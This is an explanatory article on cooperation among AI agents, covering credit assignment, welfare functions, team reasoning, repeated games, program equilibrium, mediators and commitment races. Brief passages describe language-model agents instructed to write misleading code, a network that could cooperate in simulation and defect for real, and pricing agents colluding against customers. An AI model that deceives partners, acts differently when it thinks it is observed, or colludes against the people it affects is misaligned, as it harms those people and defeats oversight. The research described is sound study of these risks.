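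The designer also has to decide what "without i" means. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) replaces the agent's action with a default action, and warns that choosing the default can be problematic. Hovering may be a reasonable default for a drone, but a car on a motorway has no neutral action, since even stopping affects the cars behind it. The aristocrat utility, an alternative, compares the result of the agent's action with the average result of all the actions it might have taken. If drone 2 flies east and south equally often, the group saves 11 houses on average, so going east scores −1 and going south scores +1. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) instead picks the default at random from the agent's own past actions.

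### A test on simulated wildfires

To compute an agent's difference reward, a designer has to know what would have happened without the agent. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents a simulator that can rerun a fire from any earlier moment. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells for up to 100 steps. The program calculates an agent's difference reward by repeating the step without the water or firebreak that the agent added and measuring how much more burns.

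Fire spreads partly by chance, so the program uses the same random numbers in both runs. In a test under slightly different rules, giving each run its own random numbers made the variance of the difference between the runs 934 times larger. Nearly half of the measurements were then negative, as if fighting the fire had helped it spread.

Moghaddasi trained teams eight times with each of four kinds of feedback and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score is the average time a cell on the map spent burning, with each cell's time capped.

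| Feedback to each agent | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward, for treating cells in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a neural network | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat every other reward in all eight paired runs. The local reward was less effective because it also gives agents credit for treating the same cell twice, or for treating cells where treatment saves nothing.

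The neural network in the last row, called a critic, learns to predict the team's future reward from the state of the fire and the agents' actions. Designers use critics because returning to an earlier moment is impossible in the real world and in most simulators. An agent's credit is the critic's estimate for the action the agent took, minus the critic's average over all the actions the agent could have taken. Moghaddasi checked four critics by rerunning the simulation from earlier moments to the end of the fire. The critics' predictions accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in the team's reward, but the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, even though these have very different abilities.

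A critic can make both kinds of error because the fire causes most of the variation in the team's reward, and any one agent's choice causes very little. The critic is also given the result of only the action the agent took, not of the other 19 possible actions. Half of the teams trained this way had stopped learning altogether, but even with that fault fixed, they did worse than teams trained on the shared reward.

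These results come from one simulator, and the replay covers a single step, so it does not count flames that a firebreak stops later.

Teams of language models are easier to replay because the text written so far determines the situation. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this to compare a team's result with and without one agent. This comparison can mislead. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents supply findings and another combines them into a report. When the researchers removed one agent's findings, the combining agent received an unfamiliar kind of input, so the difference in report quality also depended on how well it handled the missing findings. A plain shared reward was enough for that team.

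### Three ways to rank outcomes

So far, the group's value G has been easy to define, because every house counts the same for every drone. It is harder to define when the agents have different goals.

Suppose agents A and B work for two companies that could share a warehouse. They are considering three plans, worth (10, 2), (7, 4) and (5, 5), with A's value first. Switching from one plan to another would help one company only by hurting the other, so economists would call all three plans Pareto-optimal. The disagreement point, written (d_A, d_B), is what each agent expects to get if cooperation fails. Here it is (0, 0), since neither company gains anything without a deal.

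Three common welfare functions each favour a different plan:

| Welfare function | Formula | (10, 2) | (7, 4) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V_A + V_B | **12** | 11 | 10 |
| Nash | (V_A − d_A) × (V_B − d_B) | 20 | **28** | 25 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller of V_A − d_A and V_B − d_B | 2 | 4 | **5** |

The utilitarian function adds up the values, no matter who gets them. The egalitarian function depends only on the smallest gain. The Nash function, which comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, multiplies the gains, so it responds to the proportional change in each one. Moving from (10, 2) to (7, 4) reduces A's gain by 30 per cent and doubles B's, so the product rises. Moving on to (5, 5) cuts A's gain by another 29 per cent but raises B's by only 25 per cent, so the product falls.

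Now suppose B finds another warehouse that would be worth 3 to its company. The disagreement point moves to (0, 3), and B's gains from the three plans become −1, 1 and 2. B would be better off refusing the plan worth (10, 2). The Nash products of the other two are 7 × 1 = 7 and 5 × 2 = 10, so the Nash choice changes from (7, 4) to (5, 5). The sums haven't changed, so the utilitarian function is still highest for (10, 2), even though B would refuse that plan.

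B therefore gains from a better alternative even if it never uses it. It would gain just as much by inventing one, if A had no way to check. (Whichever plan they choose, they also need a reason to keep to it, which is a question of enforcement.)

The values themselves may not be comparable. Suppose B's company measures its benefits in a smaller unit, so that all of B's numbers are three times as large. The plans are now worth (10, 6), (7, 12) and (5, 15). With the disagreement point back at (0, 0), this change of unit alone makes the last plan the utilitarian choice and the middle plan the egalitarian one. The Nash choice stays the same, because tripling B's numbers triples every product.

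But Nash's formula guarantees the same choice only when an agent's values change in unit or zero point. If B's numbers come from a neural network that stretches high scores more than low ones, for instance by squaring them, B's values become 4, 16 and 25. B still ranks the plans in the same order, but the products are now 40, 112 and 125, so the Nash choice becomes the plan B likes best. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) avoids such numbers by using a mediator that learns only the direction in which each agent would most like to change the current proposal.

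### Cooperative agents that disagree about fairness

If A is utilitarian and B is egalitarian, A will propose (10, 2) and B will propose (5, 5). Each applies a formula that would give the same answer if the two companies swapped places, so neither is being selfish in principle. But if neither gives way, both get nothing. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), and expect it to arise when different organisations train their agents separately.

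Their basic example changes the payoffs of the two friends and the concert. Both still get 0 if they split up, but Bach is now worth 4 to one friend and 1 to the other, while Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. The utilitarian choice is Bach, with a total of 5, and the egalitarian choice is Stravinsky. The Nash choice is to toss a coin that both can see, which gives them average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. The product of these is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

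In the original version, where the payoffs are mirror images, every impartial welfare function recommends a fair coin, if both friends can see it. When the payoffs are asymmetric, impartial welfare functions can disagree, but an agent can still rule out some demands as unreasonable. For example, no impartial welfare function would recommend (1, 11) over (15, 10).

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. The pairs cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in Coins, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. In two asymmetric games, scores dropped slightly when both agents had learned with the same welfare function and sharply when they had learned with different ones.

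One of these games was a new version of Coins. The highest total comes from always picking up certain coins together, but this benefits one player more than the other, so an agent that dislikes inequality will sometimes take a coin for itself when it is falling behind. Its partner used a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's debit rule, counted some of these moves as defections, and punished them. That rule relies on all cooperative policies dividing the points the same way.

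Stastny and colleagues then gave the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When the partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether another welfare function would explain it. If so, the agent picks a function from its set at random and keeps cooperating. It punishes only when it detects a real defection. In the concert game, two such agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no function in common.

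The disadvantage of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts either the utilitarian or an inequality-averse function will follow the second if its partner accepts only that one. In the concert game, the friend who prefers Bach would then get 2 instead of 4. That is still better than 0, but it gives each side a reason to train an agent that accepts only one function, and two such agents with different functions get nothing. The agents in these experiments also knew each other's rewards, which agents from rival companies usually wouldn't.

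Stastny and colleagues suggest that agents might learn to discuss which principle to use. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) explores this with language models that argue from opposing ethical theories about an allocation that can't satisfy every theory. In 135 trials reported in *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargained over road space for automated and human-driven vehicles, and some negotiations ended in deadlock. When only one side aimed to be fair, the result depended on which side it was.

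Language models can also agree too easily. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) had them negotiate as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks and found that they readily reached agreements, but seldom good ones. Claude came close to the largest possible joint gain most often, in 21.2 per cent of tasks, while GPT-5.4 did so in 14.5 per cent. For each model, between 8 and 9 per cent of tasks also passed a fairness test based on the Nash product. The test was lenient, since it would accept a split of the full gain as uneven as 72 to 28.

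An equal split can be unfair or inefficient. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), negotiating models asked for identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds produced a worse joint result than was possible. The models had different projects, so equal amounts weren't worth the same to each, but they often split the resource evenly without asking what the other needed. An egalitarian welfare function compares what the agents gain from the resource, so a very unequal split can score highest.

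### What should we do?

Even agents that agree completely about values may not know what to do. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players each choose high or low and receive these payoffs:

| | B chooses high | B chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses high** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players' interests are identical, and every welfare function favours both choosing high. It seems obvious that they should, and *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (Gold and Sugden, 2007) reports an experiment in which 54 of 56 students did. But standard game theory can't explain why. A should choose high if it expects B to choose high, and low if it expects B to choose low. What B will do depends in turn on what B expects of A. Both choosing high and both choosing low are Nash equilibria, and assuming that both players are rational doesn't rule out either.

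One could assume that A has no idea what B will do and treats B's two options as equally likely. High is then worth 1 on average and low 0.5, so A chooses high. Gold and Sugden find this explanation unsatisfactory because it accounts for an obviously sensible choice by assuming that the players think each other less than rational.

A shared reward doesn't solve the problem either, since the players in Hi-Lo already receive the same payoffs. Suppose two learning agents have settled on low. If A alone tries high, the group's value drops from 1 to 0. A's difference reward, with low as the default action, is −1, so A learns to go back to low.

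In the theory of team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" The lecture notes *What Is Team Reasoning?* quote the economist Michael Bacharach, who defines team reasoning as working out the best feasible combination of actions for the whole team and then doing one's own part in it. In Hi-Lo, A compares the four combinations, finds that the team does best if both players choose high, and chooses high without first having to predict what B will do.

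Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning in steps. I am a member of a group. It is common knowledge in the group that:

- every member identifies with the group, meaning that each thinks of it as a single agent with a single aim;
- every member wants the group's value to be as high as possible;
- one particular combination of actions achieves this.

Therefore, I should do my part of that combination.

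If the group has only one member, team reasoning is the same as ordinary individual reasoning. The group's value can be any welfare function, but team reasoning works only if one combination of choices is better than all the others. In Mu and colleagues' game, where two agents score by making different choices, two combinations are equally good, and team reasoning doesn't determine which agent should choose A. Finding the best combination can also take far too much computation, as it does for teams whose members see different things and can't communicate freely.

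Team reasoning can also recommend cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation is the best outcome whether outcomes are ranked by the sum of the two payoffs, their product or the smaller of the two, although an individual reasoner still does better by defecting. Gold and Sugden regard the arguments for cooperating and for defecting as both valid, because the first treats the pair as the agent and the second treats the individual player as the agent. When people play the game once, anonymously and for money, typically between 40 and 50 per cent cooperate.

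Gold and Sugden use the theory to answer Searle's question of how acting together differs from having matching intentions. Suppose two people dispute a resource, and everyone knows that people in the first one's position usually demand all of it and people in the second one's usually back down. Each then intends to do the usual thing and expects the other to do the same. Their intentions match, but each has asked only "What should I do?" On Gold and Sugden's account, an intention is collective if it comes from team reasoning. So to tell whether two agents are acting as a team, we would have to know how they reached their decisions as well as what they did.

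### Confidence in the others

The objection to team reasoning is that it requires an agent to cooperate without first giving it grounds to expect the same from its partner. The agent may then be the only one that does its part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a team reasoner that cooperates alone gets 0 while its partner gets 5.

Even if team reasoning is valid, an agent may use it only when it is common knowledge that every member identifies with the group. The other members can then reach the same conclusion by the same steps, and they will act on it if they are rational. But agents can't gain common knowledge by exchanging unreliable messages, as the coordinated attack problem shows, and an agent can't look inside a partner to see whether it identifies with the group.

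In his own version, the economist Robert Sugden treats team reasoning as a commitment an agent adopts, and doesn't claim that it is valid for everyone. The commitment takes effect only when the agent has reason to believe that the others have made it too, that they have reason to believe the same of the rest, and so on. Gold and Sugden compare this to an international treaty that comes into force once a certain number of countries have ratified it. Each country binds itself by ratifying but doesn't have to act until enough others have ratified, so the commitments can depend on one another without being circular. Agents can get this assurance from public promises or long experience. If people in a town have always given strangers directions, each has reason to expect that the others will continue.

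Bacharach's version of team reasoning lets an agent act without being certain that the other players will reason as a team. Suppose each player has a probability ω of seeing the game as a problem for "us", and otherwise plays as an individual and defects. A team reasoner chooses the policy that gives the group the best result on average, allowing for the chance that some players won't follow it. Whether that policy is to cooperate depends on the group's welfare function.

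Take the utilitarian function first. One player cooperating alone raises the total from 2 to 5, so cooperating is the best policy however small ω is. Under the egalitarian function, with a disagreement point of (0, 0), the group's value is 3 if both cooperate, 0 if only one does, and 1 if neither does. The policy of cooperating is then worth

3ω² + (1 − ω)²

on average, while the policy of defecting is always worth 1. Cooperating is better only if ω is above one half. An agent that cares most about the worst-off member thus needs more confidence in its partner, even when that member would be the agent itself.

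### Which group counts

None of this determines which group an agent should identify with. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that choosing high in Hi-Lo can be rational for someone who identifies with the group, which leaves open whether to identify with it. Bacharach thinks some situations prompt people to think in terms of "we" without their choosing to, especially when all of them could do better than they would by acting separately. The philosopher Donald Regan held that everyone ought to cooperate with whoever else is willing, for the good of the whole world. Elizabeth Anderson thinks morality requires people to identify with all of humanity, but admits she has no argument that rationality requires it.

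Designers of artificial agents partly decide who counts when they define the group's value. They could count the agents in the team, the people the agents work for, or everyone the agents' actions affect.

Weighing consequences only for the agents is risky because their rewards may differ from what people want. Suppose a buyer's assistant and a seller's assistant both earn a reward for every deal they close. Together, they earn the most by closing deals quickly, including deals that the buyer and the seller will regret.

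Even a tiny difference can matter. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality. If both choose the same quality, they split the bonus. People outside the game care only about the quality of the service.

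If both choose 7, each gets 9. But if A drops to 6, it gets 10 and B gets 6. B then does better by dropping to 5, and so on until both choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless. Both choosing 0 is the only equilibrium, although payoffs never differ from the quality by more than 4. With a longer scale of qualities, the result would be the same even if the bonus were arbitrarily small compared to the scale. Two team reasoners would both choose 7, since that gives the highest total, 18, and people would get the best service.

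Here the team's interest coincides with everyone else's, but it doesn't when two sellers use AI agents to set prices. Suppose a high price earns each seller 5 and gives their customers a combined benefit of 2, while a low price earns each seller 3 and gives the customers 8. Agents that count only themselves or the companies they work for will choose the high price, because it earns the two sellers 10 in total instead of 6. If they also counted the customers, they would choose the low price, because the total benefit would be 14 instead of 12.

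The other welfare functions can also protect the customers, if the disagreement point includes them. If the sellers don't cooperate, they compete and charge the low price, so the disagreement point for the two sellers and their customers is (3, 3, 8). The high price would leave the customers 6 worse off, so it isn't a gain for the group as a whole. A designer who left the customers out would see only each seller's gain of 2.

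Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people don't always want AI agents to cooperate. Competition between firms keeps prices down, and some proposals for AI safety depend on AI systems competing with one another. An agent in a competitive role would undermine its purpose if it treated its opponent as a teammate.

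## Making a commitment credible when interests differ

A promise between self-interested agents, unlike a lone agent's persistent goal, helps only if each agent has a reason to expect the other to keep it. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither has such a reason.

An agent's promise becomes credible if something ensures that the agent wouldn't gain by breaking it. This can happen when the agents may meet again, when they can inspect each other's programs, or when an outside party enforces the agreement.

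### Meeting again

Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the same payoffs as before, and each follows the switching rule Grim, which never cooperates again once it detects a defection. Whether this deters A from defecting depends on five numbers:

- T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, here 5.
- R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, here 3.
- P is the payoff for mutual defection, here 1.
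- b is the weight A gives to the next round compared with this one. It is below 1 if A is impatient or the game might end.
- d is the probability that B detects a defection in the round in which it happens.

If A defects once, it gains T − R immediately. With probability d, B detects this, and A then gets P instead of R in every later round. The loss counts b(R − P) in the next round, b²(R − P) in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to b(R − P)/(1 − b). A has nothing to gain by defecting if d times this loss is at least T − R, or

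d ≥ (1 − b)(T − R) / (b(R − P))

With b = 0.9, d must be at least (0.1 × 2)/(0.9 × 2), or about 0.11, so B needs to catch only one defection in nine. The condition is the same if A plans to keep defecting until B catches it, because A faces the same comparison in every round.

The condition is much harder to meet when the future counts for less. With b = 0.7, B must catch at least 43 per cent of defections, and with b = 0.5 it must catch all of them. Below 0.5, even perfect detection is not enough. A bigger temptation also makes the condition harder to meet. If T were 11 and b were 0.9, B would have to catch at least 44 per cent of defections.

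The derivation assumes that B can't infer a defection from its own payoff, that both agents know when the punishment has begun, and that there is no known last round. If there were a known last round, neither agent could punish a defection in it, so both would defect. They would then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

Finally, the derivation assumes no false alarms. Suppose there is a probability f that a round of mutual cooperation sets off the punishment by mistake. Only the difference between d and f then deters A, and cooperation is worth less because it will end some day anyway. The condition becomes

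d − f ≥ (1 − b(1 − f))(T − R) / (b(R − P))

With f = 0.02 and b = 0.9, d must be at least 0.15. Deterrence still works, but a false alarm permanently ends cooperation after 50 rounds on average.

Repetition has other limits. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that some games, such as a nuclear war, happen only once. Repeated games also have many equilibria, so the agents still need a way to settle on one. And cooperation can collapse suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, so an agent that cheats one neighbour may lose the cooperation of others. As conditions in the model gradually changed, the largest group that could sustain cooperation went abruptly from everyone to no one.

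### Reading each other's programs

Agents that meet only once can still make credible promises if each can read the program that will act for the other. Suppose the designers of A and B each submit a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. In 2004, the economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium if neither designer can do better by changing only their own program.

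The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both designers submit this program, each gets 3. If A's designer submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. B's program responds to A's in the same round, so the threat of future punishment isn't needed.

This equilibrium is fragile because it requires exact copies. In AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the researcher Caspar Oesterheld notes that a single extra space would break it. Writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if the programs are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect" would also break it. Designers can agree on one text if they talk beforehand, but they will almost certainly write different ones if they work separately.

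### Proving that the partner will cooperate

A more robust program bases its choice on what its partner will do rather than on how the partner's code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the partner will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. Researchers call this program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if their limit on proof length is high enough, even though neither has an instruction to go first. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains, each cooperates only if it finds a proof within that limit that the other will cooperate. If the limit is too low for any proof, both defect.

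The reason is a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Take a statement p and a formal system for proving things. If the system can prove that "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p itself. Now let p be "DupocBot cooperates with its copy". The argument then runs as follows:

1. If a short enough proof of p exists, DupocBot's search will find it, and DupocBot will cooperate, which makes p true.
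2. This follows directly from DupocBot's code, so the system can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove p.
4. Both copies find the proof, and both cooperate.

A real program can't search forever, so the 2016 paper extends the theorem to proofs of limited length. The two programs can have different limits, and differences in spacing or wording don't matter. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a partner that defects.

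CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default, because the argument above works just as well with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes the outcomes of such games as counterintuitive and poorly understood, and leaves open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot.

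*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, for one specific proof system. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. CupodBot, which seemed the more trusting program, cooperates and gets the worst payoff.

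### Simulating the partner

A program could also run its partner's program and copy the result. But if programs A and B both do this, A runs B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever chooses an action. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the program simulates its partner's response to it and copies that response.

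Suppose ε is 0.01 and both designers submit this program:

1. A's program draws a random number. With probability 0.01 it cooperates and stops. Otherwise, it starts a simulation of B's program.
2. The simulated B draws its own random number. It either cooperates or starts a simulation of A's program.
3. This continues until one of the programs draws the 1 per cent chance and cooperates.
4. The program that was simulating it copies this and cooperates, and so does each program above it, up to the real A.

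The chance that the chain is still going after 100 programs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and after 1,000 programs it is about 0.004 per cent. The chance that the chain never ends is therefore zero, and the average chain has 100 programs. The real B goes through the same process and also cooperates.

If B's designer submits a program that always defects, A's simulation of it returns defection, so A's program defects 99 per cent of the time. B then gets 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 on average, far less than 3. A larger ε makes the simulations shorter but raises a defector's average payoff. With ε = 0.1, the average chain has only 10 programs, and a defector gets 1.4.

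Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat, although here the earlier rounds are only simulated. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that the simulating program and the proof-based DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though their code has little in common.

The method fails with three players because each program has two partners to simulate, and each simulated program usually simulates two more. With ε = 0.01, the number of programs grows by a factor of 1.98 at each level, so about 900 are running after ten levels. Simulating just one partner, chosen at random, doesn't always help. If A sees B defect in a simulation, A can't tell whether B is cheating or punishing C for a defection in a deeper simulation, so A doesn't know which of them to punish.

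Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, avoid this problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats that count as the number of rounds already played. When it simulates the others, it removes numbers from the front of the list, so the simulated programs count fewer earlier rounds. The simulations must therefore end, and together they form a history that shows who defected first. Such programs can support any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, but without a shared list they can't support every outcome that programs testing for exact copies can.

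### When agents see only part of the program

Agents rarely have complete access to each other's programs. A company might let others send questions to its agent without showing them how it works. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such partial access is useless if each designer can substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the partner. The program game then has exactly the same outcomes as the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For example, if B has only tested A on certain cases, A's designer can submit a program that cooperates in those cases and defects in all others.

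Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much information eight simple programs had about each other. Each program received the probability of its partner being each possible program, and cooperated if its partner was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. In simulated populations, programs that earned more became more common.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as programs received more information about each other's behaviour. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, every population ended in mutual defection if the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the partner's identity, and in full cooperation if it removed 48 per cent. When they required only 50 per cent confidence, removing 14 per cent was enough, and when they required certainty, only full access worked.

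The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an unproven assumption. The assumption concerns two pairings in which the outcome depends on whether one program can prove, within its length limit, that another program's search will fail. Nobody knows whether it can. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no single threshold separated cooperation from defection.

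### Language models as readers and writers of programs

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can take part in such games. The researchers first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when they removed the comments and the names of the strategies. It was right 84 per cent of the time when every name in the code was a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by their names. Models made more mistakes with strategies that used randomness.

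This tests only part of what an agent would need to know, because a program that cooperates with strangers for ten rounds may still defect in the eleventh or against a less generous partner. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

In a second experiment, pairs of agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play for them. After each game of ten rounds, they could read their partner's last program and write a new one. They did this ten times. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their partners and were the only ones that often wrote misleading code, but they didn't substantially outperform their opponents.

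The agents relied less on inspection than we would expect from the theory. Their programs read the partner's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and came to resemble tit-for-tat. Much of the agents' cooperation may therefore have come from playing each other repeatedly instead of from program equilibrium. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which agents trained by reinforcement learning did not learn to cooperate even though they were transparent to each other. Reading a partner's program makes cooperative equilibria possible, but it doesn't ensure that agents will find them.

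Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate which type of agent would spread through a population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In Coins, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

Language models can also help with the proofs. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal proof behind Duclaux and colleagues' results, and a separate program checked every step. These proofs concern small, clearly written programs, so they don't show that models can prove things about agents like themselves. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models for a less demanding job, interpreting other agents' code approximately.

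### Contracts, deposits and mediators

If agents can neither punish nor inspect each other, they may be able to rely on an institution instead. Dafoe and colleagues observe that institutions can support cooperation by changing the payoffs of a single encounter or by making conditional commitments binding.

Suppose A and B each hand a deposit of F to an outside party, which keeps the deposit of any agent that defects. When B cooperates, A now gets 5 − F by defecting and 3 by cooperating. When B defects, A gets 1 − F by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Any deposit above 2 therefore makes cooperating better for A whatever B does, even if the two never meet again.

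The deposit must be larger if the outside party makes mistakes. If it detects only half of all defections, F must be above 4. If it also wrongly takes the deposit from one cooperator in ten, defecting raises the chance of losing the deposit by only 0.4, so F must be above 5. A cooperator then loses at least 0.5 on average to mistaken penalties, but still does much better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

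This deposit is meant to rule out defection, whereas the exit penalties discussed earlier let an agent leave when a better offer outweighs the penalty. The deposit also requires someone who can tell whether an agent has defected.

A conditional contract avoids this problem if the outside party carries out the agreement itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund values a dollar spent on climate change at 2 units, whoever spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaner streets in its own town at 3. Each gets 30,000 units if both spend on their streets and 40,000 if both spend on the climate. If only one spends on the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000, so they face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

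Suppose both funds can pay into an account that sends the money to a climate charity if both pay and returns it otherwise. A fund that holds its money back then gets 30,000, because the other fund gets its money back and spends it on its own streets. Both funds do better by paying in.

A mediator can do the same for actions. A and B may each let the mediator choose for them. If both do, it cooperates on behalf of both. If only one does, it defects on that agent's behalf. This table shows what A gets:

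| | B uses the mediator | B cooperates directly | B defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A uses the mediator** | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **A cooperates directly** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **A defects directly** | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Using the mediator is never worse for A than acting directly, and it is better if B uses it too. The agents have to trust the mediator, but they don't have to read or trust each other.

Agents can sometimes bind themselves without any outside party by taking turns giving up options. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to nuclear disarmament. Each side takes a step only after verifying the other's last one, and the steps have to be arranged so that neither side ever gains by stopping. An AI system could do this by adding code that rules out certain strategies. But this doesn't always lead to a good outcome, and working out whether it can may take far too much computation.

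### When the program is a neural network

The usual objection to program equilibrium is that a modern AI system's source code doesn't reveal much about its behaviour. A neural network's code consists mostly of numbers set by training. Cooper and colleagues accept that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do.

They reply that a program can still simulate a network it doesn't understand. This requires a copy of the network and enough computing power to run it, possibly many times. It also works only if the network can't tell a simulation from the real encounter. Otherwise, the network could cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality, an undetectable change of the kind Duclaux and colleagues describe. They hope that methods for studying the internal workings of neural networks will help other agents predict what a network will do.

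A partner must also know that the program it has read is the one that will act. An agent could publish a cooperative program and run another, or a person could override the program's choice. Some agents will not want to publish their programs at all. On AXRP, Oesterheld gives the example of trading programs, whose owners have little reason to show competitors how the programs work.

The theory may still be a useful model even where nobody can prove anything. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggests that the proofs could stand for good but imperfect beliefs about a partner, and Oesterheld agrees. It is unclear whether the logic behind DupocBot carries over to such beliefs, because it relies on Löb's theorem, which is about proof.

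### Racing to commit first

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. Suppose two agents have to divide 10 units, and each can commit in advance to accept nothing less than 8. If neither commits, they split the units equally. If one does, the other does better by accepting 2 than by getting nothing. If both do, there is no deal:

| | B commits to 8 | B doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|
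| **A commits to 8** | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| **A doesn't commit** | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

Each agent wants to commit before the other does, so each has a reason to act before finding out what the other is doing. If they can't see each other's choices and neither has a reason to give way, then in the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each commits with probability 0.6. Both commit and get nothing 36 per cent of the time, and each averages 3.2 units instead of 5.

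Reading each other's programs doesn't solve this by itself. If a program reads that its partner is committed to demanding 8, its best response is to accept 2. A designer who expects this has a reason to submit a program that demands 8 without reading the other program. If both designers do this, both get nothing.

A more careful commitment is for A to demand 8 only from a partner that refuses an equal split. Two agents with this commitment get 5 each, whereas two that demand 8 unconditionally get nothing. A partner that demands 8 unconditionally also gets nothing from A, so if it can see A's commitment in time, it does better to accept the equal split. The drawback is that A gives up the chance to get 8 from a partner that would have yielded.

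The agents still have to agree on which split to accept. Any split that gives each more than 3.2 is better for both than leaving the matter to chance, including a 6–4 split in favor of either agent. If A insists on one split and B on another, they again face the normative disagreement that Stastny and colleagues studied.

### Credible threats

Whatever makes a promise credible can make a threat credible too. Suppose X demands 3 units from Y and threatens, if Y refuses, to do damage that would leave Y 10 units worse off and X 1 unit worse off. If Y refuses, X gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so Y can safely ignore it. But if X can submit a program that is certain to do the damage unless Y hands over the 3 units, Y does better to hand them over.

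A milder version of this can happen inside a program equilibrium. In AXRP, Oesterheld describes a pair of programs in which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 60 per cent of the time. If the first player submits any other program, the second defects. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the second player gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 on average, and the first gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The first player accepts this because it would get at most 1 by refusing. Program equilibria can therefore support very unequal agreements as well as fair ones.

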